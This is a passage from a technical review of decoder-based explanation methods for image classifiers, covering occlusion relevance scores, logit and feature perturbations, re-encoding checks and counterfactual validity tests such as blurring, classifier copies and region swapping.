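| Fashion-MNIST, 5th | 0.824 / 0.888 | 0.843 / 0.879 | 0.878 / 0.885 | 0.888 / 0.889 |
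| CIFAR, last | 0.277 / 0.399 | 0.334 / 0.334 | 0.377 / 0.520 | 0.381 / 0.533 |
| CIFAR, 3rd | 0.298 / 0.386 | 0.355 / 0.377 | 0.458 / 0.462 | 0.398 / 0.502 |
| CIFAR, 5th | 0.325 / 0.367 | 0.321 / 0.371 | 0.466 / 0.453 | 0.441 / 0.456 |

For VGG's last layer on MNIST, hiding the square with the highest ClaDec relevance reduces accuracy to 0.772, while hiding the one with the lowest leaves it at 0.993. Grad-CAM gives 0.914 in both cases because VGG's grid has only one position at that layer. The heat map is therefore uniform, all 16 squares tie, and 0.914 is the accuracy with a randomly chosen square hidden.

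ResNet keeps a larger grid deeper into the network, which suits Grad-CAM. At the third-to-last layer on CIFAR, Grad-CAM's gap is 0.105, against 0.004 for ClaDec. Since anyone using Grad-CAM would pick a layer where it works, it seems fairer to compare each method at the best of its three layers. ClaDec then has the larger gap in five of the six combinations of network and data, for example 0.234 against 0.089 for VGG on MNIST. The exception is ResNet on CIFAR, where Grad-CAM's gap is slightly larger, at 0.152 against 0.143. The ResNet figures for MNIST are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 0.165 over five runs.

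Schneider and Vlachos consider the test better suited to Grad-CAM, because a heat map directly gives scores that can be added up. But ClaDec has a larger advantage, because it scores each square by hiding it and running the classifier on the covered image. Its ranking already uses the classifier's responses to the same images that later determine the accuracy, while Grad-CAM uses only the original image. One could also use those 16 responses to rank the squares without a decoder, by how much hiding each one lowers the logit of the predicted class. The test is therefore more useful as evidence that reconstructions respond to the right parts of the input than as a way of finding those parts.

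### What the relevance score measures

Schneider and Vlachos describe the score as a measure of how much the whole reconstruction changes, but the formula adds up only the changes in the hidden pixels. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and hiding the first changes their reconstructed values from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.1). The formula gives $0.1^2 = 0.01$, whereas the whole change is $0.1^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.26$. The omission matters most near the output. In one example, covering part of a shoe with a square left the fifth-to-last layer's reconstruction almost unchanged outside the square, but the last layer's reconstruction looked completely different. The formula leaves out much of that difference because it lies outside the square.

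In early layers, the score also mostly measures the contrast between the grey square and whatever it covers, because the reconstruction is nearly a copy of the input, square included. If the grey has the value 0.5, covering a white background (1.0) scores $144 \times 0.5^2 = 36$, while covering an object of value 0.4 scores $144 \times 0.1^2 = 1.44$. The empty background then seems 25 times as relevant as the object. Schneider and Vlachos saw this at the fifth-to-last layer with photographs of a mouse and a woman, where the white background scored as most relevant and the object as least relevant. For ResNet on CIFAR, hiding the "least relevant" square at this layer even did slightly more damage than hiding the "most relevant" one. Adding up all the pixels wouldn't help, because nearly all of the change is inside the square. Subtracting the reference autoencoder's score for the same square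 might help, since the reference copies the grey square too.

The square also adds a shape to the image. On the black background of an MNIST digit, a grey square can look like a 0 or like part of an 8 or 9. This probably explains why ResNet's accuracy on MNIST was at most 0.877 when the square ClaDec rated least relevant was hidden, far below its accuracy on uncovered digits. VGG's accuracy hardly dropped. Schneider and Vlachos suggest that ResNet is more sensitive because it preserves more spatial detail up to its last layer, which lets a false shape influence the output directly.

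The decoder may also fail on such images, since it learned only from uncovered ones. Teterwak and colleagues ran into this problem when they rotated photographs by 90 degrees, decoded their logits and rotated the results back. Textures such as brushwood came out fairly well, but animals, which are nearly always upright in ImageNet, were badly distorted. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier or the decoder had failed. Schneider and Vlachos mention earlier work that fills the gap with generated content, which avoids the unnatural grey patch. However, the generator might put back the evidence one wanted to remove.

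### How large a change must be to flip the label

Accuracy counts only the cases in which the label changes from right to wrong or back. Whether a label changes depends on how much evidence the perturbation removes, and also on how far ahead the winning class was. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, derive the exact relation. Let the margin $m$ be the gap between the largest logit and the second largest, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in all the logits. If a perturbation flips the label, then

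$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

For a change $\Delta$ in the logits to let another class $j$ overtake the winning class $c$, the difference $\Delta_j - \Delta_c$ must be at least as large as the margin. The difference between two entries of a vector is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the vector's Euclidean length, so $\Delta$ must have length at least the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. For example, if the logits are 8, 5 and 1, the margin is 3, and no change shorter than $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ can flip the label. Lowering the first logit by 1.5 and raising the second by 1.5 is a change of exactly this length, and it ties the two at 6.5. This is again a projection onto the decision boundary, this time of the logits.

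The inequality holds for any classifier and any perturbation, so it also applies to the grey square. Comparing 16 squares on one image is fair because the margin is the same each time, but comparing different images is harder because their margins differ. An image with a large margin can lose a lot of evidence and keep its label, while a borderline image may change its label whichever part the square hides. If the misread 9 has a margin of 0.3 between 7 and 9, a change of length 0.21 is enough to correct it. Erasing the dot might then restore the label 9, but so might erasing a harmless piece of the stem. A more convincing test would erase several pieces of equal size and compare how much each erasure lowers $z_7 - z_9$.

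Kalita and Singh tested whether flips provide information about a prediction's correctness that its margin does not. They applied six mild changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. The size of the change in pixels was a poor guide to its effect. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels half as much as the brightness increase did, yet it flipped 21.7% of the labels given by convolutional networks, while the brightness increase flipped 2.8%.

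They then grouped images with similar margins and checked whether the logits of wrongly classified images moved further than those of correctly classified ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC averaged 0.515 over seven networks on four datasets with three runs each. Most flips happened to images with small margins. A score that combined label stability with confidence stability reached 0.819 for the convolutional networks, and the highest softmax probability alone reached 0.876.

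Stability was more informative when something had distorted the confidence itself, as in adversarial examples, which often receive very high confidence. When attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255, the stability score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83, while the softmax probability scored 0.37, worse than chance. Attackers who knew about the test could evade it by also making their images stable, but only 6% to 9% of those attacks still changed the label.

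The inequality can also be used to identify, without perturbing them, images whose labels are unlikely to flip. Kalita and Singh applied the six changes to 1,000 unlabelled images, recorded the largest logit change for each and derived a threshold from these values. A new image whose margin exceeds the threshold receives a certificate. With the permitted failure rate set at 5%, 23.2% of the images received one, and in the worst of the 84 runs only 0.3% of all images had a certificate and flipped anyway. If a certified image keeps its label after a perturbation, we learn little about what the decision depends on. The threshold applies only to the perturbations used to set it, so a test with grey squares would need a new one.

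### Varying one number in a capsule

Perturbing the representation avoids unnatural inputs, though it can produce unnatural representations. Capsule networks were an early test case because their decoder draws a digit from only 16 numbers. Sabour and colleagues changed one of the correct digit's 16 numbers at a time, in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to +0.25, and decoded each result. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled the thickness or slant of the strokes, or several properties together, such as size and thickness. Some affected only one part of the digit. In a 6, for example, one number controlled the length of the upper stroke and another controlled the size of the loop.

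The ends of the sweep change a typical number by more than its own size. If a slot's vector has length 0.9 spread evenly over its 16 numbers, each number is 0.225, and the ends of the sweep change it by 0.25. This also changes the vector's length, and with it the score, so a 6 that loses its loop at the end of the row has changed in score as well as style. In the even case, raising one number by 0.25 increases the length from 0.90 to 0.99, and lowering it by 0.25 reduces the length to 0.87.

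The sweep shows what a number describes, but not whether the classifier needs it. The score depends on the square of each number, so a number whose sign separates wide digits from narrow ones contributes equally to the scores of both. The slot may encode width mainly because the decoder needs it to draw the digit.

Sweeps are hard to compare across classes, because the same number can mean different things in different slots. To address this, Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues (2019), in *DeepCaps*, attach a class-independent decoder to a much deeper capsule network for harder images. They state that each number is then guaranteed to represent the same property in every class. Sharing the decoder encourages this, but "guaranteed" seems too strong, because the decoder could interpret one number differently depending on the others.

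### Shifting, scaling and disturbing the logits

One can calculate in advance how perturbing the logits affects the decision. Teterwak and colleagues perturbed the logits of a standard ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained one, then decoded them with the generator they had trained for each classifier. They kept the generator's random input fixed, so every difference between the images came from the logits.

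Adding the same constant $a$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, because the constant cancels out of the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + a}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + a}} = \frac{e^a e^{z_c}}{e^a \sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_c$$

The reconstructions changed even though the classifier's decision and its confidence stayed exactly the same. For the adversarially trained network, shifts between −0.3 and 0.3 mainly affected contrast and sharpness, but in a hockey scene three players also seemed to merge into one at larger shifts. For the standard network, shifts of up to 0.1 altered some colours or suppressed part of the content.

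Such a change might exist only in the generator. To check, Teterwak and colleagues made photographs brighter or darker, ran them through the classifier and calculated which constant, added to the new logits, would best recover the original ones. For the adversarially trained network, this constant rose steadily with brightness, so the classifier itself represents brightness partly as a shift in its logits. For the standard network, the constant rose at first and then fell. This kind of check is worth repeating elsewhere, because if a perturbed representation seems to control a visible property, changing that property in real images should move the representation correspondingly.

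Multiplying all the logits by a positive number keeps the winning class but changes the confidence. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top probability is 0.67. Doubling them raises it to 0.87, and halving them lowers it to 0.51. Teterwak and colleagues scaled the logits by factors from one half to two. For the adversarially trained network, this changed almost nothing in the reconstructions except contrast and sharpness, which makes sense if the network is less confident about blurred, low-contrast photographs. They infer that the direction of its logit vector represents the content of the image. For the standard network, the content of the reconstructions also changed slightly, such as the shape of a coral reef.

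Random noise had a stronger effect. Teterwak and colleagues added independent noise with a variance of 0.55 to each logit. Over 1,000 classes, this moves the logit vector by about $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.55} \approx 23$. They measured the typical distance between an image's logits and the average logits of its class as 43.78 for the adversarially trained network and 42.33 for the standard one, so the noise moves the logits more than half that far. Pictures from the adversarially trained network remained recognisable as versions of the same image, while those from the standard network changed much more. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the tighter grouping of the standard network's logits, but the distances differ by only 3%, which is weak evidence. Each network also has its own generator, and one generator may be more sensitive to noise than the other.

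An adversarial attack can produce the opposite mismatch, in which the decision changes but the reconstruction does not. Teterwak and colleagues attacked photographs with a single step along the gradient and decoded the resulting logits. For the standard network, some reconstructions changed with the label. A fire engine, for example, changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. For the adversarially trained network, the reconstructions stayed about as good as before, although the labels were now wrong. Kalita and Singh's inequality suggests that this is possible because a flip may need only a small change in two of the 1,000 logits, which need not visibly alter the reconstruction. Anyone who perturbs an input should therefore record both the logits and the reconstruction, because neither reliably shows how the other changed.

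### Scoring words through a decoder

Some methods use decoded perturbations only as raw material for a simpler explanation. LIME, for instance, fits its linear model to the classifier's answers on perturbed copies of the input. For short texts this leaves little to work with. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2020), in *LioNets*, point out that a sentence of six words has only $2^6 = 64$ versions with some words removed, from which LIME draws 5,000 samples. Small changes to the input can also cause large changes at the second-to-last layer, on which the final decision depends. LioNets therefore perturbs that layer:

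1. Compute the representation of the text at the second-to-last layer.
2. Change one number at a time, multiplying it by 0, ¼, ½, 2 or 4.
3. Decode each altered representation into a list of word weights.
4. Run each decoded list through the whole classifier and record the probability.
5. Fit a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, to predict these probabilities from the word weights.

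Multiplying each word's coefficient by its weight in the original text gives the word's contribution to the decision. The reader sees a bar chart of words instead of a picture, and never sees the decoded texts, which usually make no sense to people.

Mollas and colleagues tested LioNets on 454 YouTube comments, 120 of them hateful, and on 5,574 text messages, 747 of them spam. For the harmless comment "aliens really, Mexicans are people too", the classifier gave a probability of 0.00208 for hate speech. The word "are" raised this probability according to LioNets but lowered it according to LIME. Removing the word reduced the probability to 0.00197, which supports LioNets. In a harmless text message, the two methods disagreed in the same way about the word "wife", and removing it reduced the probability of spam from 0.00014 to 0.000095.

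Both checks are sensible, but they use two hand-picked examples in which the classifier was already almost certain, and neither word could have changed the decision. The first difference is about one hundredth of a percentage point.

Mollas and colleagues also claim that their perturbed examples lie closer to the original than LIME's. At the second-to-last layer, the average distance for the YouTube comment was 0.22 for LioNets and 0.94 for LIME. For the text message, the distances were 0.35 and 0.81. However, the LioNets distances are measured before decoding, while the probabilities come from running the classifier on the decoded texts. If the decoder is inaccurate, the representations of those texts may be much further from the original, and the linear model could then be describing the classifier's behaviour around texts quite unlike the original. Mollas and colleagues do not report the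 distance after decoding, though they do acknowledge that training a decoder on a frozen network is the hardest part of the method.

### Turning features up and down

A single number in a large network rarely has a clear meaning, so recent methods change a direction or a group of directions. Neukirch and colleagues use their diffusion decoder for this, in a procedure they call FeatInv-Viz. They first split the feature vector at each position into a sum of parts $\phi_i$, called concepts, with an existing method that finds them without labels. Then they reduce one concept $c$ to a quarter of its strength:

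$$\phi' = \phi - 0.75\,\phi_c$$

They decode the original and the altered features with the same random seed and calculate the colour difference at every pixel. Since a diffusion decoder invents detail, they repeat this with five seeds and take the median difference at each pixel. If a twig moves in only one of the five pairs, that movement doesn't show up in the median.

Their example uses photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue songbird, and splits ConvNeXt's features into three concepts. Reducing one concept mainly changed the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves. The resulting maps are 256 by 256 pixels, much finer than heat maps enlarged from the feature grid. But Neukirch and colleagues rescale each map before displaying it, so a concept with a faint effect can look as important as one with a strong effect. They also don't report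 how the reductions affected the classifier's score for "indigo bunting". The maps show where each concept appears in the picture, but one would have to run the altered features through the rest of ConvNeXt to learn whether the classifier relies on the branches to recognise the bird.

Reducing concepts worked better than strengthening them. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that a strengthened concept can exceed anything in the decoder's training data. They found a related problem when they averaged the features of two photographs. Pictures decoded from an equal mixture usually matched the requested features least well, although a bird from one photograph and a landscape from the other sometimes combined convincingly.

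Gu and colleagues make finer edits with a sparse autoencoder, which in their case describes each image patch by about 32 active features out of 16,384. To change feature $k$ in patch $p$, they add

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

Here $h_p$ is the patch's representation, $z_{p,k}$ is the feature's strength and $w_k$ is its direction. A factor $\gamma$ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. Decoding the sparse description directly would be simpler, but its errors would mix with the intended edit. Gu and colleagues edit only the smallest set of patches that holds 80% of the feature's total activation.

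The edited reconstructions helped a language model predict a feature's activation more as images than as text. In a test with 200 features, they raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when it saw all the images, but accuracy stayed at about 67% when it saw only a one-sentence description written from the same images. Summarising the images in a sentence may therefore lose much of what the reconstructions add.

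Features of the summary token are closer to a classifier's decision, but the decoder can't draw them because it receives only patches. Gu and colleagues therefore look for patch features that are both active in the image and influential for the chosen summary feature, and then push the patches along a weighted combination of those directions. Following the summary feature's gradient directly can have a larger effect on the representation without that effect appearing in the decoded picture. At the same overall strength, the gradient moved the summary feature by 342.5 inside the network, compared with 99.8 for a combination of 256 patch features. But the picture decoded after following the gradient had collapsed, and when Gu and colleagues passed it back through the encoder, the feature had fallen by 18.5. With the combination, it had risen by 33.9.

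To test whether the selected patch features support the summary feature, Gu and colleagues edited the highest-ranked ones, random active ones and the lowest-ranked ones. The summary feature changed by an average of 7.70, 0.23 and 0.01, respectively. Part of the difference arises because the highest-ranked features were stronger and so received larger edits. Relative to the size of the edit, the effects were 1.94%, 0.20% and 0.02%, so the ranking still holds. The same patch feature ranked highest in all three summary features that they broke down in detail. It is most active in the background, away from the bird, and seems to indicate that an object is present elsewhere in the image. Editing it alone changed the appearance of nearly the whole picture, so the most influential component of a summary feature need not correspond to any particular part of the bird.

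## Checking whether the classifier agrees with the reconstruction

When Gu and colleagues passed an edited picture back through the encoder, the feature they had tried to strengthen was weaker. Without this step, a reader would have thought the picture showed the feature strengthened. This re-encoding check, which passes a reconstruction back through the classifier, needs only one run of the classifier per picture. How much it proves depends on what one compares and on whether the decoder's training already rewarded passing the check.

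### Label, probabilities, representation

Let $\phi$ be the representation given to the decoder and $\hat{x} = D(\phi)$ the resulting picture. One can compare the classifier's results for $\hat{x}$ with those for $\phi$ at three levels:

| What has to match | Condition | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The same class has the largest logit | The picture has enough evidence for this class to win |
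| Probabilities | $p_c(\hat{x}) \approx p_c(\phi)$ for every class $c$ | The evidence for the other classes is also about right |
| Representation | $\lVert\Phi_\ell(\hat{x}) - \phi\rVert \approx 0$ | From layer $\ell$ on, the classifier receives nearly the same numbers |

If the representations match exactly, so do the probabilities and the label, because the later layers compute them from the same numbers. An approximate match doesn't guarantee the same probabilities or label. In the earlier two-class example, the representation was $(1, 2)$ and the score was $3\phi_1 - 4\phi_2 = -5$. If re-encoding gives $(5, 5)$, the error has length 5, but the score is still −5 and the probabilities are identical. If it gives $(1.7, 1.1)$, the error has length only 1.14, but the score is +0.7 and the label changes. Reporting the probabilities along with the distance is therefore worthwhile.

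The distance also needs a baseline, such as the distance to the nearest real photograph, which Shirahama and colleagues used to show how far RCDM's pictures were from their targets. Comparing probabilities can also miss some differences. Teterwak and colleagues changed their reconstructions by adding a constant to every logit, which leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparing the logits would reveal such a shift.

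A picture can closely match the original's representation and still look wrong. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) describes images and sounds generated to match a natural example at one stage of a network. When that stage was late in the network, people often could not recognise them. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw something similar when they weakened the penalty that kept their images natural. A match at a late layer shows only that the classifier hardly distinguishes the picture from the original. The 2023 study also found that people recognised a network's metamers more easily when other networks recognised them too, so running a second classifier can help to identify pictures that only the first one recognises.

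### FeatInv's pictures in three classifiers

Neukirch and colleagues re-encoded 10,000 pictures from each version of FeatInv, their diffusion decoder. They measured how often the classifier's label for the original photograph was also its first choice for the reconstruction (top-1), or among its first five (top-5). They also compared the two feature grids position by position, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles:

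| Classifier | Top-5 / top-1, full grid | Top-5 / top-1, pooled | Cosine, full grid | Cosine, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87% / 63% | 47% / 22% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt | 94% / 76% | 42% / 18% | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| SwinV2 | 95% / 81% | 47% / 23% | 0.57 | 0.14 |

FeatInv's training does not use the classifier's output on the reconstructions, so these figures are a genuine test of agreement. They are high for the full grid, although ResNet50 gives more than a third of the reconstructions a different label.

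The drop with pooled features is surprising because all three classifiers compute their logits from the pooled vector alone. The pooled decoder therefore received everything the decision depends on, and a perfect decoder could have reached 100%. The 18% to 23% it reached shows how much this decoder failed to put into its pictures, but is little evidence of what the vector contains. The cosine similarities exaggerate the failure because they also penalise features that appear in the wrong place, which would not affect the decision.

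Images that don't reconstruct any particular input can also match labels at a high rate. Neukirch and colleagues had MiniSD, the image generator inside FeatInv, draw 10,000 pictures from class names alone. ResNet50's top label matched the class name for 68% of them, and its top five labels included it for 89%. The rates for ResNet50's reconstructions were 63% and 87%, though reconstructions are checked against the classifier's label for a photograph rather than a class name. Still, these results suggest that a generic picture of a class can pass the label check about as often as a reconstruction of a particular photograph. For SwinV2, the reconstructions did better, matching 81% of the time against 72% for the pictures drawn from class names.

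Neukirch and colleagues also ran each set of reconstructions through all three classifiers:

| Judging classifier | Pictures from ResNet50's features | Pictures from ConvNeXt's features | Pictures from SwinV2's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87% / 63% | 92% / 72% | 94% / 77% |
| ConvNeXt | 85% / 60% | 94% / 76% | 95% / 79% |
| SwinV2 | 87% / 65% | 95% / 80% | 95% / 81% |

ResNet50 gives pictures decoded from SwinV2's features the original prediction 94% and 77% of the time, more often than it does for pictures decoded from its own features. The scores depend much more on which network's features were decoded than on which classifier labels the pictures. Neukirch and colleagues take the table as a sign of robustness, and it does make it unlikely that the pictures contain hidden patterns that work on only one network. But it also means that agreement can't show what is specific to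 one classifier. SwinV2's reconstructions look more like the photographs, and any competent classifier will tend to give a near copy the same label as the original. The original photograph would score 100% with every classifier, but it wouldn't explain their decisions.

Images on which the classifiers disagree would be more informative. Suppose one network labels a 9 as a 7, while two others label it correctly. If all three label the first network's reconstruction as a 7, the decoder has made that network's error visible. If all three label it as a 9, the decoder has repaired the digit and hidden the error.

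### Label-changed pictures and the blur test

A label-changed reconstruction passes the check if the classifier assigns it to the target class. The share of reconstructions that pass is called validity. Many methods reach nearly 100%, partly because their training rewards it. Mirror-CFE, which moves the representation across the decision boundary and decodes it, trains its decoder on the classifier's responses to the decoded pictures. High validity then shows that the training worked, but not whether the decoder drew a recognisable 9 or added a faint pattern that the classifier labels as a 9.

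Chowdhury and colleagues also measured the stricter kinds of agreement. Intended and actual confidence differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 2.4 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on images of blood cells. The errors in the representation were 0.012, 0.013 and 0.085 respectively. Confidence was almost as accurate on blood cells as on MNIST, but the representation error was about seven times as large. The classifiers for these two datasets have different architectures, so the errors aren't strictly comparable, but accurate probabilities clearly don't guarantee an equally accurate representation.

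To detect adversarial changes, Chowdhury and colleagues blurred the pictures and measured validity again. They reasoned that blur destroys faint patterns but leaves visible shapes intact, so a large drop suggests an adversarial example. Each cell shows validity before and after blurring. PGD is a standard adversarial attack, and ExpGAN and C3LT are two earlier counterfactual methods that use image generators:

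| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.0 / 0.74 | 1.0 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| ExpGAN | 1.0 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.50 |
| C3LT | 1.0 / 0.79 | 1.0 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, first picture past the boundary | 1.0 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, reflection | 1.0 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

On MNIST, Mirror-CFE is far more stable than the other methods. Chowdhury and colleagues call some of its first pictures past the boundary adversarial on Fashion-MNIST and blood cells, though, and its validity after blurring is 0.99 on both datasets. That figure is an average over each dataset, and they judged selected examples, so a few of those examples could be among the failures. But PGD, a deliberate adversarial attack, also keeps a validity of 0.99 on blood cells, so the blur test doesn't work there.

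The test also raises false alarms. Chowdhury and colleagues describe ExpGAN's pictures as looking like the target class and too little like the input, so the changes are visible. Yet on MNIST these pictures lose more validity than the attack's do.

Blurring can move pictures into the target class. For two optimisation methods in the same comparison, REVISE and CEM, validity rose after blurring. On MNIST, it rose from 0.02 to 0.15 for REVISE and from 0.03 to 0.16 for CEM. On blood cells, it rose from 0.11 to 0.37 for REVISE and from 0.14 to 0.44 for CEM. Some of the pictures that pass the test may therefore be classified as the target class because of the blur. Blurring the unchanged originals too, and counting how many of them end up in the target class, would measure this effect.

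### A copy of the classifier with different weights

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use a different test for adversarial changes. They train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and check whether the counterfactual changes its decision too. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that carry over:

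$$\text{NA} = \frac{\text{flips in both networks}}{\text{flips in the original classifier}}$$

One of their classifiers was trained to recognise smiles in photographs where a small copyright tag often appeared with a smile. DiME, the diffusion method guided by the classifier's loss, flipped its decision for 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the copy, so only about 11% of all the images had a counterfactual that worked in both. For a smile classifier trained without the tags, DiME flipped every image and 91% of the flips carried over. A method's score on one classifier is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another.

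This test works better with a network trained to imitate the original classifier than with one trained independently. If the original relies on the copyright tag, a network trained on its outputs should too, and a counterfactual that removes the tag should change both predictions. A classifier trained on clean photographs would ignore the tag, so the test would wrongly reject a correct explanation.

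The new method in the same paper, SCE, had a non-adversarial rate of 100% on the tagged photographs. But SCE searches for its counterfactuals using a smoothed imitation of the classifier, so a test with another imitation favours it. The same group later warned in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) that an edit without any recognisable meaning can pass the test if it works on many networks, as some adversarial patterns do. In that study SCE scored 96.5% on a hair-colour classifier, though it often painted masks and textures onto the faces.

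### Whether the intended feature moved

A picture can also reach the target class for a reason other than the intended edit. The 2026 paper presents DiDAE, the full version of Bender and Morik's method for editing CLIP's representation along one direction at a time. An edit counts as a "verified" flip only if the actual classifier changes its decision on the decoded picture and re-encoding the picture shows that the chosen component moved in the requested direction.

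The researchers tried this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. They had filtered its training photographs so that it would learn to rely on the jets of water that fireboats spray. For the water-jet direction, a linear imitation of the classifier predicted 444 flips. The classifier itself changed its decision on 109 of the decoded pictures, and 92 of these also passed the re-encoding check. Another direction, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", ranked second to the water-jet direction with 309 predicted flips, but only 4 were verified. Part of the gap between predicted and verified flips may come from the imitation rather than the decoder, because the classifier used features from a different encoder, DINOv3.

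The second condition is lenient because it checks only the sign of the movement. A component that moves by 1% of the intended amount passes. The condition also ignores movement in other components. In a similar experiment with railway cars, edits along a direction named "tracks" often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails. Comparing the entire re-encoded representation with the intended one would be stricter.

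Retraining provides evidence from outside this loop. The researchers took the edited pictures in which only the shortcut had changed and added them to the training data with their original labels. The fireboat classifier's accuracy then rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on real photographs without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. One would expect the larger gain on photographs without a jet if the classifier had relied on the jet. If the edits had worked through an invisible adversarial pattern, training on them would probably not have taught the classifier to ignore water jets.

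### What a fair control would look like

High validity means little without knowing how often a simpler change would have worked. *Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers* (Matsui, Taki and colleagues, 2022) includes this comparison for a classifier that assigns flattened maps of brain activity to one of seven tasks, such as moving a limb or listening to a story, with about 92% accuracy. A generator takes a map and a target task and produces a changed map. The control multiplies the difference between the average maps of the original and target tasks by a factor between 0 and 5, which the researchers tuned in the control's favour, and adds the result to the original map.

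The classifier assigned the target class to 476 of the counterfactuals made from the 478 maps it had labelled correctly, compared with 4 of the controls. For the 40 maps it had misclassified, the target was the true task, and the classifier assigned that task to all 40 counterfactuals and 2 controls. The generator evidently does more than add the average difference between two tasks.

However, the generator's training loss included the classifier's decision on its output, whereas for the control the researchers used the classifier's decisions only to choose the factor. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a meaningful change from an adversarial one. A better control would be a generator trained the same way but without the classifier's decision in its loss, because it would show how far realistic changes alone can move the decision.

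Matsui and colleagues applied the generator to the same map eight times and subtracted the third result from the eighth, which left a faint texture unlike any real brain activity. When they added 12 such textures to real maps, the classifier assigned an average of 55% of the maps to the texture's class, compared with 14% by chance. They suspect that the textures reflect the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Some of the 476 successes may depend on these textures.

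They also removed parts of each change to see how much of it the flip required. They set every pixel of the change below a chosen percentile to zero and added the rest to the original map:

| Share of the change removed | Correctly classified maps that reached the target | Misclassified maps that reached the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 476 of 478 | 40 of 40 |
| 20% | 470 | 40 |
| 40% | 327 | 39 |
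| 60% | 125 | 38 |
| 80% | 9 | 24 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The misclassified maps needed much less of the change, probably because they were closer to the decision boundary. It is less clear which parts of the change were unnecessary, because the paper describes a threshold on signed values, which removes the strongest decreases first instead of the weakest changes. Ranking the pixels by absolute value would identify the unnecessary parts more directly.

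### Swapping changed regions back

When a 7 becomes a 9, the generator may close the loop, thicken the stem and shift the whole digit slightly. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, test which of these changes matter to the classifier by undoing some of them. The method, DAC for short, has four steps:

1. Turn a real image $x_R$ of class $i$ into a counterfactual $x_C$ of class $j$, and keep the pair only if the classifier gives $x_C$ a probability of at least 0.8 for class $j$.
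2. Score each pixel by how much its change contributes to the new decision.
3. Turn the highest-scoring pixels into a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside, and smooth its edges.
4. Copy that region from the real image into the counterfactual, and measure how far the classifier returns to class $i$.

One of the scores they use in step 2 adapts Integrated Gradients, which normally compares an image with a black one. Here the comparison is between the real image and its counterfactual:

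$$a_k = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}\big(x_R + \alpha(x_C - x_R)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages the gradient of the target class's probability $f_j$ along a straight line between the two images. A pixel scores zero if the generator left it alone, or if it changed but the classifier is insensitive to it. The image with the copied region and its effect are then

$$x_H = m\,x_R + (1-m)\,x_C, \qquad \Delta f = f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C)$$

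Suppose the classifier gives the counterfactual 9 a probability of 0.05 for 7. If restoring the gap in the loop, which covers 5% of the image, raises this probability to 0.85, the effect is $\Delta f = 0.80$. If restoring an equally large piece of the stem raises it only to 0.07, the change to the stem hardly matters. Eckstein and colleagues display the mask with the lowest value of size minus effect. The loop mask scores $0.05 - 0.80 = -0.75$, so they would choose it over a mask that covers 30% of the image and has an effect of 0.90, which scores $0.30 - 0.90 = -0.60$.

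To compare ways of scoring pixels, they enlarge the mask step by step and take the area under the curve of $\Delta f$ against mask size. A score near 1 means that small regions are enough to restore the original class. The table gives the best of five gradient-based methods in each case:

| Images | Random regions | Plain difference between the pair | Best ordinary saliency map | Best map that uses the counterfactual |
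|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Fly synapses | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Even or odd number of triangles | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

On digits, subtracting one picture from the other works as well as any gradient method. The synapse images are electron microscope images of fruit fly brains, which a network can sort by neurotransmitter although human experts can't. On these images, the generator apparently also makes changes that matter little to the classifier, and the gradients help to filter them out.

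A decoder that learns a class from its own training data may draw features the classifier doesn't use, and swapping shows which ones it does use. In the earlier example, a classifier recognised 9s only by a small mark in the corner, but the decoder drew a loop, a stem and the mark. Changing the loop or the stem back would leave the label at 9, while removing the mark would return it to 7. Eckstein and colleagues' generators need the same check because they learn to translate between classes without the classifier. Unlike covering part of an image with a grey square, swapping replaces each region with content that fits the place, though a visible seam could still affect the result.

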